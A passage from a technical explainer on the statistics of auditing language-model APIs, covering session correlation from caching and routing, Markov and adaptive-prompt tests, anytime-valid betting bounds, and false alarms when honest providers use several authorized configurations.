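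In the two-server example it is far too cautious, since replies from one server still vary. Survey statisticians measure this kind of loss with the design effect. Let σ² be the variance of one draw, coded as 1 for compliance and 0 otherwise, and let ρ be the correlation between two draws in the same session. The total for a session has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ², which is larger than for independent draws by the factor

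1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Dividing n by this factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent draws that would estimate the average equally well. When a cache repeats one reply throughout each session, ρ is 1, the factor is m, and the effective sample size is S. The session-count bound therefore corresponds to the largest possible design effect.

With two servers, ρ is 1/96. A single account with 5,000 draws has an effective sample size of 94, and more draws from that account cannot raise it above 96. The table shows the effect of dividing the 5,000 draws among more accounts while keeping the radius at 0.002 nats.

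| Accounts | Draws from each | Effective sample size | Actual false-alarm rate | Session-count bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 94 | 99% | none |
| 10 | 500 | 807 | 7.5% | none |
| 100 | 50 | 3,310 | 0.03% | none |
| 1,000 | 5 | 4,800 | 0.001% | 27% |
| 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.001% | 0.009% |

With 100 accounts the test already works well, but the bound is above 1 and guarantees nothing, because it has to allow for worse kinds of dependence. If every account had a cache that repeated its first reply 50 times, the false-alarm rate with 100 accounts would be 44%, although each draw would still comply with probability 4%.

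The design effect describes only variance, so it is a mistake to use the effective sample size in an exponential bound. Suppose one session in 1,000 reaches a faulty server that complies with every request, and the rest comply 2% of the time, for an average rate of 2.1%. An auditor makes 100 draws in each of 20 sessions and flags the endpoint if the compliance rate is 5% or more. The within-session correlation is 0.047, the design effect is 5.6 and the effective sample size is 356. Using 356 as n, the one-sided bound gives a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. But a single faulty session produces 100 compliant replies out of 2,000, which is enough to flag the endpoint, and the chance of at least one such session is 2%. The session-count bound gives 74%, which is valid but of little use.

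An auditor can estimate the correlation ρ from the spread of the session averages, or use clustered standard errors, which compute the uncertainty directly from that spread. Both work best with many sessions. With only twenty, usually no session would reach the faulty server, and the estimated correlation would then be close to zero.

### How real services tie draws together

Services have commercial reasons to keep a user on one machine. A model has to process the whole prompt before it can reply, and prompt caching stores the results so that a later request with the same beginning can reuse them. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers for caching in September and October 2024. They compared response times for prompts they had just sent and for new random prompts, using 250 of each. Eight providers cached prompts, and seven of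 those shared a cache across all their users for at least one model.

Prompt caching stores intermediate calculations instead of replies, so in principle it leaves the output distribution unchanged. In practice, Gu and colleagues found small differences in OpenAI's embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers. When the model answered from the cache, each number differed from its usual value by around 0.0001 or less. The researchers suspect that the cache stored its numbers at lower precision. Some services also return a stored reply when a new prompt is similar enough to an old one. That would create the repeated replies of the worst case, but Gu and colleagues did not study it.

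For most audits, the routing that supports caching probably matters more than the cache itself. According to OpenAI's prompt caching guide, as of November 2026, cached results stay on individual machines, and OpenAI chooses a machine for each request based on current load and a hash of the prompt's first tokens. Traffic above 15 requests a minute can spill over to other machines. An auditor who repeats one prompt at or below that rate may therefore keep reaching the same machine. Routing was apparently less consistent in 2024 for OpenAI's embedding model. Gu and colleagues had to send a prompt 25 times before they could detect caching, which they took as a sign that requests went to several servers at random.

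OpenRouter's *Prompt Caching* documents a stronger version of the same effect. After a request uses a cache, the gateway sends later requests with the same opening messages to the same provider. The gateway can also keep a conversation on the first model chosen by one of its automatic routers, which select a model for the user. An auditor who repeats a prompt to learn what OpenRouter's users typically receive could measure one provider many times.

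The two-server example can arise during an ordinary update. For customers gradually moving traffic to a new deployment, Fireworks AI's *Prompt caching* advises splitting it by user or session rather than at random, so that caches stay useful. During the move, each account gets either the old deployment or the new one. *CertClaim* also reports false accusations across sessions.

Anthropic's Claude service had a fault of this kind in August 2025. According to the company's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a routing error sent some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer prompts, and the replies got worse. The error affected about 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Routing was "sticky", so a user who reached a wrong server was likely to return to it. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least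 one message go to the wrong type of server. Other users saw normal performance, and the company describes the resulting reports as confusing and contradictory.

Requests that arrive together can also share a condition without sticky routing. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) attributes small differences between replies to server load. A busy server processes more requests per batch, batch size changes the order in which the server adds numbers, and rounding makes the result depend on that order. The company asked a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero to describe the physicist Richard Feynman and got 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 replies gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With software that removed the effect of batch size, all 1,000 replies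 were identical.

A coarse grader would ignore most of these differences. They could matter more for the border inputs of Chauvin and colleagues, where a rounding error can decide between the tied tokens. Three draws made within the same second might all return the same token because the server load was the same. This evidence doesn't give a typical value of ρ for audit prompts, so an auditor has to measure it for each service.

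### Spreading a budget over sessions

If new sessions cost nothing, one draw per session is the best design when only the average matters. In practice, opening an account takes time and may cost money. Suppose each new session costs as much as c draws. For a fixed budget, the variance of the average is smallest at

m = √( c(1 − ρ)/ρ )

draws per session. With ρ = 1/96 and c = 10, that is about 31. The formula relies on an estimate of ρ, for which the auditor can run a pilot with at least two draws in each of many sessions. If the auditor needs a guarantee that holds for any dependence inside a session, only the number of sessions counts, and extra draws in a session do not lower the bound.

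How an auditor starts a new session depends on the service. On OpenRouter, the auditor can set a session identifier for each block of requests, and OpenRouter then uses it for routing in place of the opening messages. If the audit concerns only one provider, the auditor can instead name that provider in each request. On OpenAI's service, changing the opening tokens may send requests to different machines, but it also changes the prompt, so the reference draws need the same variation. New accounts help where routing depends on the account. Spreading the requests over several days guards against conditions such as load, which affect every account at once.

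Running more sessions also makes an auditor less likely to miss a fault. If a sticky fault affects 16% of sessions, an auditor who runs one session has an 84% chance of not encountering it. With 20 sessions, the chance is 3%. For a fault that affects 0.8% of sessions, the auditor needs 574 sessions to have a 99% chance of encountering it, and taking more draws within each session does not reduce that number.

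In a two-sample comparison, the auditor should use the same prompts and the same number of draws in every session and shuffle whole sessions, not single replies, between the two endpoints. If the sessions are independent, the false-alarm rate is then correct however replies depend on one another within a session, and the auditor does not need to estimate ρ. The number of sessions limits how low this rate can be. Four sessions from each endpoint can be labelled in 70 ways, and a test that treats the endpoints symmetrically gives the same result when the two labels are swapped, so the smallest attainable false-alarm rate is 2/70, or 2.9%. With five from each, there are 252 labellings and the minimum is 0.8%.

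## Earlier turns, adaptive prompts and repeated tests

Draws in one session can depend on each other through a condition that the auditor cannot see. An audit can also depend on earlier steps that the auditor can see. A model conditions each reply on the earlier turns of the conversation, and auditors often choose the next prompt after reading the last reply. Auditors who monitor a service also repeat the test whenever new replies arrive, and may stop as soon as the evidence looks strong enough.

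### Replies that depend on the last reply

Suppose an auditor sends 200 harmful requests in one long conversation. The reference model complies 1% of the time after a refusal and 51% of the time after a compliant reply. Its long-run compliance rate is still 2%, but its compliant replies come in runs of about two. The rule "flag the endpoint at eight or more compliant replies" has a false-alarm rate of 14.7% here, compared with 4.9% for i.i.d. draws.

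In a Markov chain, each outcome depends on the past only through the outcome just before it. Write W(b|a) for the probability that category b follows category a. As *Asymptotic equipartition property for a Markov source having ambiguous alphabet* (2022) explains, the probability of a string depends only on its first symbol and on the number of transitions between each pair of symbols. The useful summary of a log is therefore its second-order type, which lists the frequency of each consecutive pair. The log "refuse, refuse, comply, comply, refuse" contains each of the four possible pairs once, so each has frequency 1/4 in its second-order type.

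Let Q(a,b) be the frequency of the pair (a,b) in a log of n replies, and let Q(b|a) be the share of the pairs starting with a that end with b. The divergence of the log from the reference chain is

D(Q||W) = Σ_a Σ_b Q(a,b) ln( Q(b|a) / W(b|a) ).

The upper bound has the same proof as for ordinary types, with W compared to a chain whose transition probabilities are exactly Q(b|a):

Pr( second-order type = Q ) ≤ exp( −(n−1) D(Q||W) ).

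The lower bound is harder to prove. Csiszár notes that one proof uses Peter Whittle's exact formula for the number of sequences in a class. According to *New Understanding of the Bethe Approximation and the Replica Method* (2013), that number grows exponentially with n, at a rate equal to the conditional entropy of a symbol given the one before it.

With both bounds, Sanov's theorem carries over. For a set E of pair distributions,

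(1/n) ln Pr( second-order type ∈ E ) → −min D(Q||W),

where Q ranges over the members of E whose first and second symbols have the same distribution. A long log always comes close to meeting this condition, because every reply except the first and the last is the second half of one pair and the first half of the next. As before, the result requires that the types of actual logs can approach the minimum. Csiszár adds that the theorem is informative even for i.i.d. draws. If an auditor selects i.i.d. logs for an unusual pattern of pairs, the selected logs behave in the limit like a Markov chain, so apparent memory in a flagged log may be a product of the selection.

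Second-order types can reveal changes that leave the overall rate the same. Suppose the served model complies with 2% of requests regardless of what it did before. Its long-run rate matches the reference, but D(Q||W) is 0.0161 nats per turn, almost the same as the divergence between compliance rates of 5% and 2%.

The prefactor is much larger for second-order types than for ordinary types. There are k² pair counts, but they must add up to n − 1, and a conversation must leave each category as often as it enters it, except at the first and last turns. That leaves k² − k free counts, so the number of second-order types grows like n to the power k² − k, while the number of ordinary types grows like n to the power k − 1. With five categories, the power rises from 4 to 20. For a radius of 0.05 nats and a 1% false-alarm rate, the auditor needs about 2,390 turns instead of 531 draws.

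### What a model remembers

A model's next reply may depend on more than its last one. Finite-state types allow for this by giving the conversation a state, which a fixed rule updates after each reply. The next reply's probability may depend on the past only through this state, and the type records how often each reply occurs in each state. If the state is the last reply, these are second-order types again. An auditor could also use as the state whether the model has complied at least once, which has two values, or the last three replies, which have 125 values in the five-category example and leave 500 free probabilities to test.

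A language model does not obviously fit any such scheme. It reads the full text of the conversation, and a context of only 1,000 tokens from the Llama 3 vocabulary can take about 10^5,108 values. That number is finite, but too large for a bound that counts states to be useful. Coding the replies into categories makes the fit worse. Two refusals with different wording fall into the same category but may lead to different next replies, so the categories need not form a Markov chain even if the texts do. Csiszár makes the same point about continuous data, where quantization destroys the Markov property. An auditor who treats coded replies as a Markov chain is therefore making an assumption about the model. The method of types can test a longer memory against a shorter one, but only up to a length the auditor fixes in advance.

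Starting a new conversation for every draw is usually simpler. *SLICE* (2026), which estimates what share of an endpoint's traffic goes to a different model, relies on this. It uses 28,000 replies per model and prompt, each from a separate call with no conversation history, which justifies treating one model's replies as i.i.d.

To study behaviour over several turns, the auditor can count a whole conversation as one draw, for example by running five-turn conversations and recording only the most harmful reply in each. The auditor's later turns may respond to the model's replies as long as the rule for choosing them stays the same, because separate conversations are then still i.i.d. As with sessions, Agrawal's bound requires 270 conversations in the running case, whatever the model remembers from earlier turns.

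### Tests on one string of tokens

An auditor who knows the model's next-token probabilities can allow for unlimited memory, by comparing each token with the model's own prediction at that point. Radvand, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Statistical Tests for LLM-Generated Text Detection using Finite Sample Concentration Inequalities*, use this idea to decide whether a given model wrote a text. For each token they take −ln p, where p is the token's probability given everything before it, and subtract the average value of −ln p under the model's distribution at that point. If the model wrote the text, the difference has mean zero at every step, whatever came earlier. The probability that its average over N tokens is at least t away from zero is at most

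2 exp( −(Nt/c) min(1, t/c) ),

where c is a constant times the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Neither the number of types nor the number of states appears in the bound.

The paper's test chooses between known models by picking the one that gives the text the highest probability. Both error rates fall exponentially with the text's length in tokens, N, if the models' predictions differ by at least a fixed average divergence per token and no possible token has a probability below some floor. The paper suggests that the errors would still become exponentially small if the divergence shrank in proportion to 1/√N. Its formula does not support this, because for small divergences the exponent is proportional to N times the divergence squared, so it would stay constant as N grew. The theorem also does not specify its constants, so it cannot be used to set a sample size.

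Radvand and colleagues tested the method without direct access to the model's probabilities. It detected 82.5% of the model's texts on average at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Detection fell to 48.6% in the worst case when they altered the texts to evade it.

### Choosing prompts after reading replies

Now suppose every prompt starts a new conversation, but the auditor chooses each one based on earlier replies. The reference model complies with one prompt 5% of the time, and 2% of the time on average across the pool. An auditor who keeps returning to prompts that have produced compliant replies will use that prompt more and more often. If the auditor then compares the observed compliance rate with the pool average, an unchanged model will look exactly like the served model in the two-outcome example.

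The remedy is to record the prompts along with the replies. The joint type J of an audit lists the frequency J(x,a) of every pair of prompt x and coded reply a. An audit with adaptive prompts closely resembles a channel with feedback in information theory, where a sender transmits symbols over a noisy line and sees what arrived before choosing the next symbol. The prompts correspond to the symbols sent, and the replies to the symbols received. Csiszár and Körner analysed such channels in 1982.

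Let W(a|x) be the probability that the reference gives reply a to prompt x, and suppose the auditor follows a fixed rule for choosing prompts. The replies then determine the prompts, so the probability of a whole log is the product of W(a|x) over its pairs, and only the joint type matters. Compare W with an imaginary model that answers prompt x with the frequencies observed for x in J. Under the same rule, that model gives the logs of type J a total probability of at most 1. Each of these logs is less probable under W by a factor of exp(−nD(J||W)), where

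nD(J||W) = Σ_x n_x D(P̂_x||W_x),

the sum from the prompt-by-prompt test, with n_x draws of type P̂_x for prompt x and W_x as its reference. The probability of joint type J is therefore at most exp(−nD(J||W)), just as for a list of prompts fixed in advance. If the auditor chooses partly at random, the argument holds for every outcome of the random choices, and so on average.

With m prompts, k categories and n draws in total, there are at most C(n+mk−1, mk−1) joint types. For two prompts, five categories, a radius of 0.05 nats and a 1% false-alarm rate, this gives a total sample size of 1,097 draws. The proof assumes a finite list of prompts and a model that does not change and answers each call independently. An auditor who writes new prompts during the audit has no fixed m to put into the formula.

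The matching lower bound can fail when the auditor chooses prompts adaptively. With a fixed list, every joint type that can occur has a probability of at least exp(−nD(J||W)) divided by a polynomial in n. Suppose the model complies with prompt A half the time. The auditor sends A as long as the replies alternate strictly between complying and refusing, starting with a compliant reply, and switches permanently to prompt B once the pattern breaks. Consider the joint type in which every prompt is A and half the replies comply. Its divergence from W is zero, so the fixed-list bound would give it a probability of at least one over a polynomial in n. But only one log has this type, and its probability is 2^(−n).

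Csiszár states the general result, in which the state may be any function of the past. He and Körner used the upper bound to show that feedback cannot exponentially improve the chance of decoding a message correctly when the sender transmits faster than the channel's capacity. An auditor likewise needs only the upper bound to control false alarms. The earlier proof that no test could have a better miss exponent used the lower bound, and that proof does not extend to adaptive prompts. A good choice of prompts may well reveal a change sooner.

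### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

All the bounds so far apply to one sample size, chosen in advance. An auditor who runs a separate test with a 1% false-alarm rate every month has an 11.4% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If the auditor knows in advance that there will be twelve tests, splitting the 1% equally among them keeps that chance at or below 1%.

Testing a growing sample after every reply is worse, because the number of tests has no limit. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who continuously checks an ordinary p-value is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually. Many of these false rejections come early. *Betting against the simulator* (Bortolato, 2026) simulated a standard test of whether two distributions match, repeated after every ten observations, up to 500. At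 a nominal error rate of 5%, the repeated test gave a false alarm in 32% of runs.

An auditor can cover every sample size by allowing a false-alarm probability of δ/(n(n + 1)) at each n, since these add up to δ. With the method of types, the test in the running case then needs 837 draws. Treating the audit as a series of bets gives a better bound.

### A bound for every sample size at once

When draws are i.i.d. from either a known reference P or an alternative Q, the likelihood ratio of Q to P begins at 1, and each draw a multiplies it by Q(a)/P(a). If P is the true source, this factor has a mean of 1, or less if Q allows outcomes that P rules out. When the mean is 1, the ratio is a martingale, which means that its expected value after the next draw equals its current value, whatever the earlier draws were. A gambler's wealth in a fair game has the same property.

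If the auditor stops the first time the ratio reaches 1/δ, the mean of the ratio on stopping is still at most 1. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the ratio ever reaches 1/δ is therefore at most δ. This is Ville's inequality, published in 1939. The auditor can check the ratio after every draw and stop at any time without raising the false-alarm rate above δ. In Balsubramani's terminology, an e-variable is a non-negative statistic whose mean under P is at most 1. The earlier proof for convex sets used one.

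If the auditor knows Q, a sequential test can need far fewer draws. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, flags the endpoint when the likelihood ratio reaches 99 and clears it when the ratio falls to 1/99. For compliance rates of 2% and 5%, both error rates are about 1%. Ignoring the small overshoot at the end, the test takes an average of 371 draws when the model is unchanged and 277 when it has changed. The best test with a fixed sample size needs 779.

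When Q is unknown, the auditor can divide the initial stake among all possible alternatives. The average of their likelihood ratios is still fair. The Krichevsky–Trofimov mixture does this with a particular set of weights, and it amounts to a simple forecasting rule. After n draws, of which n_a gave outcome a, it gives outcome a the probability

(n_a + 1/2) / (n + k/2)

on the next draw. The mixture's probability for the whole sample, K(x), is the product of these forecasts.

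To turn this into a bound on the KL divergence, compare K(x) with exp(−nH(P̂)), the probability that the sample's own frequencies give it. Let R be the second divided by the first. Its logarithm is the sum of a term that depends only on n and one term g(n_a) for each outcome, where

g(m) = m ln m − Σ_{j=0}^{m−1} ln(j + 1/2), with g(0) = 0.

The step from g(m) to g(m + 1) grows with m, because ln(1 + 1/m) is greater than 1/(m + 1/2). The sum is therefore largest when one outcome takes all the draws. In that case

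R = Π_{i=0}^{n−1} (i + k/2) / (i + 1/2).

The first factor is k. For i ≥ 1, the logarithm of the factor is at most ((k−1)/2)/(i + 1/2), which by the same inequality is at most ((k−1)/2) ln((i+1)/i). These bounds add up to ((k−1)/2) ln n, so R is at most k n^((k−1)/2).

The sample's probability under P is exp(−n[H(P̂) + D(P̂||P)]). Dividing K(x) by it gives a wealth of at least exp(nD(P̂||P)) / (k n^((k−1)/2)). By Ville's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ,

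n D(P̂||P) < ln(1/δ) + ((k−1)/2) ln n + ln k for every n.

For five categories and δ = 1%, the table gives the sample size at which a type 0.05 nats from the reference counts as different.

| Bound | Holds for | Draws |
|---|---|---|
| Agrawal | one sample size | 270 |
| Method of types | one sample size | 531 |
| Method of types, split over all n | every sample size | 837 |
| Krichevsky–Trofimov mixture | every sample size | 360 |

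The mixture covers every sample size, yet it needs fewer draws than the method of types needs for a single fixed sample size. The number of types grows like n^(k−1), while the corresponding factor for the mixture grows only like the square root of that. Using the exact product for R instead of its upper bound lowers the requirement to 330. For two outcomes and a radius of 0.0163 nats, the mixture needs 518 draws, compared with 326 for the bound with prefactor 2 at a fixed n.

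The same argument covers adaptive prompts and Markov chains. The auditor keeps a separate forecast for each prompt, or for each possible previous reply, and multiplies all the factors together. Every factor is fair given what came before, so with probability at least 1 − δ

Σ_x n_x D(P̂_x||W_x) < ln(1/δ) + Σ_x [ ((k−1)/2) ln n_x + ln k ]

at all times, where both sums run over the prompts or previous replies that have occurred so far. For two adaptively chosen prompts, the requirement falls from 1,097 draws to 615. For a Markov chain with five categories, it falls from about 2,390 turns to about 1,380. The list of prompts no longer has to be fixed in advance, though every new prompt raises the threshold.

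A long record of unchanged behavior makes a later change harder to detect. Suppose a model complies with 2% of requests for the first 10,000 draws and 5% after that. The earlier draws dilute the new ones, so the pooled type crosses the threshold only after about 2,400 more draws, compared with 518 if the rate had been 5% from the start. An auditor can detect the change sooner by dividing the stake among several starting dates. With equal shares on twelve monthly starts, a change at the beginning of a month takes about 680 draws to detect. Zhou and colleagues place a separate bet on every possible starting point.

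### Audits that place bets

Published sequential audits use the same inequality but choose bets that suit what the auditor can observe. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, compare a certified model with its current version. They send each prompt to both and give each reply a score between 0 and 1, such as its toxicity. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier scores, places the bet. If the certified model's reply scores b and the current model's scores b′, the wealth changes by the factor

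( 1 + φ(b) − φ(b′) ) / e^ε.

The test checks for any change in the distribution of scores when ε = 0 and allows small changes when ε is positive. The distance between the models is the largest average value of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any permitted network could achieve. If this distance is at most ε, the mean factor is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1. The auditor does not have to sort the scores into categories, so the threshold does not depend on k. However, the wealth barely grows until the network has learned where the two distributions differ.

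In their experiments, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral to remove their safety training, saving ten altered versions of each. They allowed a false-alarm rate of 5% and up to 2,000 prompts per test, and ran each test 48 times. For Llama 3, the test detected even the versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs, and it needed fewer prompts for versions further from the original. When both sets of replies came from the same model, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%. Each model had only 24 such runs, so a rate below 5% means at most one false alarm per model. The theorem is therefore better evidence than the experiment that the test controls false alarms.

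An auditor can also bet on token counts. Providers charge by the token, but a model can write the same text with different tokens, so a provider could report "Morocco" as three tokens when the model produced one. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) uses the model's next-token probabilities to estimate how many tokens the model uses on average to write a given text. The evidence E from each reply is the reported number minus this estimate, and the auditor's wealth is multiplied by 1 + λE, where λ is the size of the bet. For an honest provider E averages zero, so the bet is fair whatever its size.

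Ville's inequality also requires that the wealth never become negative, which limits λ. Artola Velasco and colleagues set λ to 90% of the largest value that kept the factor positive on 400 honest trial replies, which gave λ = 0.07 for Llama-3.2-1B. With this λ, the factor would turn negative if a report fell more than 14 tokens short of the estimate. This did not happen in their experiments, but choosing λ from trial replies can only make it unlikely.

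If a provider added exactly one token to every bill and the estimates had no noise, a test with a bet of 0.07 would reach the threshold of 20 after 45 replies. In the simulated audits, detection took fewer than about 70 replies for providers that split one, two or three tokens per reply, and took longer on average when they split fewer. There were no false alarms in 150 runs with an honest provider for each of three models, but each run stopped after 100 replies. Artola Velasco and colleagues note that their guarantee of eventual detection assumes the provider does not change its reporting during the audit. The method also needs next-token probabilities, and an auditor would probably need a legal right of access to get them for a closed model.

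Model substitution is harder to detect when the endpoint sends only some requests to another model. In the IRIS audit, Zhang and colleagues simulated an endpoint that answers 30% of requests with a substitute. Their betting test took about 28 replies on average to detect a model of another size from the same family and about 68 for a distinct model, with a detection rate above 99%. When only the temperature changed, the test raised an alarm within 200 replies in about 1% of runs, and they count such an audit as undecided. With a permitted false-alarm rate of 5%, the betting test gave false alarms in 0.45% of honest runs and Wald's test in 2.35%.

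Bortolato's method lets the auditor choose prompts during the audit and does not require known probabilities. For each API reply, the auditor generates eight replies to the same prompt from a local copy of the advertised model and scores all nine. The basic bet multiplies the auditor's wealth by nine times the API reply's share of the total score. If the API serves the advertised model, the nine replies are interchangeable and the API reply's share averages exactly 1/9, however bad the score is. When the API differs only slightly from the advertised model, using eight local replies instead of an unlimited number reduces the wealth's growth rate by a ninth.

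The advertised model was a small Qwen model with 8-bit weights, and the substitutes were either smaller or more heavily compressed. Each prompt was a request for a random choice, such as a colour or a number. Favouring the prompts that had won the most so far, while sometimes trying others, cut the number of queries by up to 61% compared with random selection. False alarms occurred in at most 5.3% of runs, within simulation error of the permitted 5%.

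When the local replies answered a random prompt instead of the one actually sent, every run ended in a false alarm. Bortolato proves that with many local replies and the best score, the average factor by which each reply from an honest API multiplies the wealth tends to 1 plus the chi-square divergence between the two reply distributions. For the prompt with 5% compliance in a pool with 2%, this factor is 1.046. The log of the wealth then typically grows by 0.0163 nats per reply, so the wealth passes 20 after roughly 184 replies.

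Training a score in advance on a guessed substitute saves many queries if the guess is good, but the test can miss the change entirely if the guess is wrong. A score trained on one substitute needed 23 to 50 queries when the API used that substitute or a similar one, while scores learned during the audit needed 36 to 218. When the API served the right model but made its most common answers more frequent, as lowering the temperature would, the score trained in advance never detected the change, while the learned scores always did, after 78 to 130 queries. Averaging the wealth from both kinds of score performed nearly as well as the better kind in each case.

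### What an adaptive audit can conclude

An auditor who hunts for failures cannot use the results to estimate how often a model fails in general. Zhou and colleagues therefore test the claim that no sufficiently common group of inputs has an accuracy below a chosen threshold. The auditor bets against whichever group looks weakest. Zhou and colleagues applied this method to a system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but between 58% and 100% depending on the category. The adaptive auditor learned to sample the weak categories more often and needed fewer notes than strategies fixed in advance, except for one that was given the weak categories at the start. In a simulated audit, a strategy given the weak group in advance needed only 15 to 25 observations.

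Passing such an audit is weaker evidence. Zhou and colleagues test it as a separate claim and prove that, until the auditor has used up a preset budget, the probability that a valid test confirms a pass cannot exceed the test's error rate. Even after that, a pass shows only that this auditor's strategy did not find a failure. In their simulations, auditors using unsophisticated strategies often passed systems with a real weakness.

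An auditor who wants an average can still choose questions adaptively by drawing them at random with known probabilities. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) develops bets for this purpose. If the auditor makes some questions very unlikely, for example because they seem uninformative, the range of valid bets shrinks.

All these guarantees also depend on the reference staying valid throughout the audit. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026), which audits whether resellers deliver the reasoning effort a customer selects, repeated its tests of three models on four dates about two weeks apart. With identical settings, the gap between high and low effort at the original provider changed over time, mostly because the low setting's behavior changed. An auditor who compared a reseller with references stored weeks earlier could blame the reseller for the provider's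 own changes, and a bound that holds for every n would not prevent this. Querying the provider and the reseller on the same day avoids the problem.

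## When an honest service has several legitimate output distributions

Every test so far has compared the endpoint with a single reference distribution, but an honest provider may have several. For example, a company that sells a coding assistant can switch the model's reasoning on or off, add its own system prompt, or store the weights in a more compact number format while still serving the model it advertises. Each of these authorized configurations has its own output distribution.

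### More draws make it worse

Suppose a model complies with 2% of harmful requests in its default configuration and 3% under an authorized system prompt. An auditor who knows only the 2% figure uses the two-outcome bound to keep false alarms below 1%, so the radius, (ln 200)/n, shrinks as the number of draws n grows. If the provider is using the system prompt, the auditor flags the provider about 5% of the time with 500 draws, half the time with 2,400 and 99.9% of the time with 10,000.

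A better statistic would not help. A test is consistent if, for every distribution other than the reference, its miss rate goes to zero as n grows. Auditors want this property because enough draws will then reveal any substitute. But the 3% distribution also differs from the reference, so a consistent test must eventually flag it too. *CertClaim* calls this the budget paradox.

How much this matters depends on who chooses the settings. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* presents its test's sensitivity to temperature changes as a strength. That makes sense for an API where the customer sets the temperature, since the test should flag a provider who ignores the customer's setting. In a coding service, the provider usually sets the temperature, so a change may be legitimate.

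Small differences can remain even when the settings are identical. The same paper compared three models across two types of graphics processor. At a nominal 5% level, the rank-based test flagged 5.8% to 9.4% of runs, and the Hamming test flagged 8.4% to 14.2%.

### False alarms in coding services

*CertClaim*, from November 2026, measured the problem for coding agents, which read, edit and run code on a developer's behalf. It covers eight claimed models, three with open weights (Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3-Coder and Devstral) and five closed ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each has six to nine authorized configurations, which the researchers compiled from public documentation and common practice. They combined the models with two agent programs and three sets of tasks to make 18 settings, with about 37,000 episodes in total, each a single attempt at a coding task.

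The researchers scored how the agents worked, for example how many calls they made and how they moved between editing and testing. They first compared these scores with the default configuration alone, at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. In the open-weight settings, false alarms averaged 23.7% with one batch of six episodes and 37.0% with four batches. When the researchers used the same scores but allowed for every authorized configuration, the rate was at most 3.9%. Only the reference had changed, so the choice of scores cannot explain the false alarms.

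They also ran six published tests with their original budgets, including four mentioned earlier. The other two are LLMmap, which identifies a model from its replies to eight queries, and AgentProv, which tests how a model chooses between tools that do the same job. They call a test valid in a setting if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate is at most 5%.

| Test | Valid settings | Honest audits flagged, lowest to highest setting |
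|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 1 of 18 | 11.1% to 77.1% |
| LLMmap | 11 of 18 | 0% to 48.1% |
| Rank-based uniformity test | 0 of 13 | 69.0% to 71.4% |
| KBF | 12 of 18 | 0% to 100% |
| IRIS | 7 of 18 | 0% to 59.5% |
| AgentProv | 0 of 18 | 50.9% to 83.3% |
| *CertClaim* | 18 of 18 | 0% to 7.1% |

The definition of validity is lenient. Model Equality Testing passed in its one setting despite flagging four of 36 honest audits, because so few audits leave a wide interval. The 18 settings also provide less evidence about the published tests than their number suggests, because those tests do not use the coding tasks and the study reuses their results in every setting with the same claimed model. The rates count all configurations about equally, so a provider that nearly always used the default would set off fewer false alarms. Switching reasoning off had a particularly strong effect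 on Qwen3.5-27B, where Model Equality Testing, IRIS and the rank-based test flagged every such audit.

Even in the default configuration, Model Equality Testing and LLMmap each flagged 14.6% of honest services, and AgentProv flagged 20.0%. The researchers suspect that the thresholds of these tests do not allow for variation between sessions, a problem that adding configurations to the reference would not fix.

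### Widening the ball

Tolerating more difference from the default makes room for other legitimate distributions, but it can also let a substitute pass. Suppose the authorized system prompt raises compliance from 2% to 6%. The 6% distribution is 0.0267 nats from the default, so the radius must be larger than that. The ball then contains every compliance rate from zero to 6%, so no number of draws can expose a substitute that complies 4% of the time.

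*CertClaim* found the same problem with Qwen3.5-27B. The researchers compared three altered versions of the model: an official 4-bit version, an edited version meant to preserve its behaviour, and one with its tendency to refuse removed. These versions were typically 1.7 to 3.1 units of random variation from the default, while three of the authorized configurations were typically 4.6 to 13.5 units from it. The researchers then chose the smallest tolerance that let every authorized configuration pass at the 5% level. Although they chose it using the honest audits themselves, which favours this remedy, the test caught none of the three altered versions. Across all substitutes, it detected the substitution in 26.3% of audits.

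Tolerance is better suited to the small numerical differences between machines, though it still requires many samples when the alphabet is large. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* shows that if the auditor must accept distances up to t₁ and reject distances beyond t₂, the number of extra samples needed depends on t₁/t₂² rather than t₁/t₂. Halving both distances therefore requires more samples, even though their ratio stays the same.

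Another approach is to use only evidence that the configuration does not affect, but this cannot detect a substitute that matches the claimed model on that evidence. KBF, which relies on factual questions, raised no false alarms for Qwen3-Coder or Devstral, but when a substitute replaced either model, it missed the substitution in between 12.5% and 46.2% of audits.

### A ball around every configuration

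A list of references works better. Let R_1, …, R_L be the output distributions of the L authorized configurations. The auditor flags the endpoint only if the type lies outside the ball around every one of them, that is, if

D(P̂||R_j) ≥ ε for every j.

If the provider is honestly using configuration g, a false alarm requires the type to be outside the ball around R_g in particular. Hence

Pr( false alarm ) ≤ Pr( D(P̂||R_g) ≥ ε ) ≤ C(n+k−1, k−1) e^(−nε).

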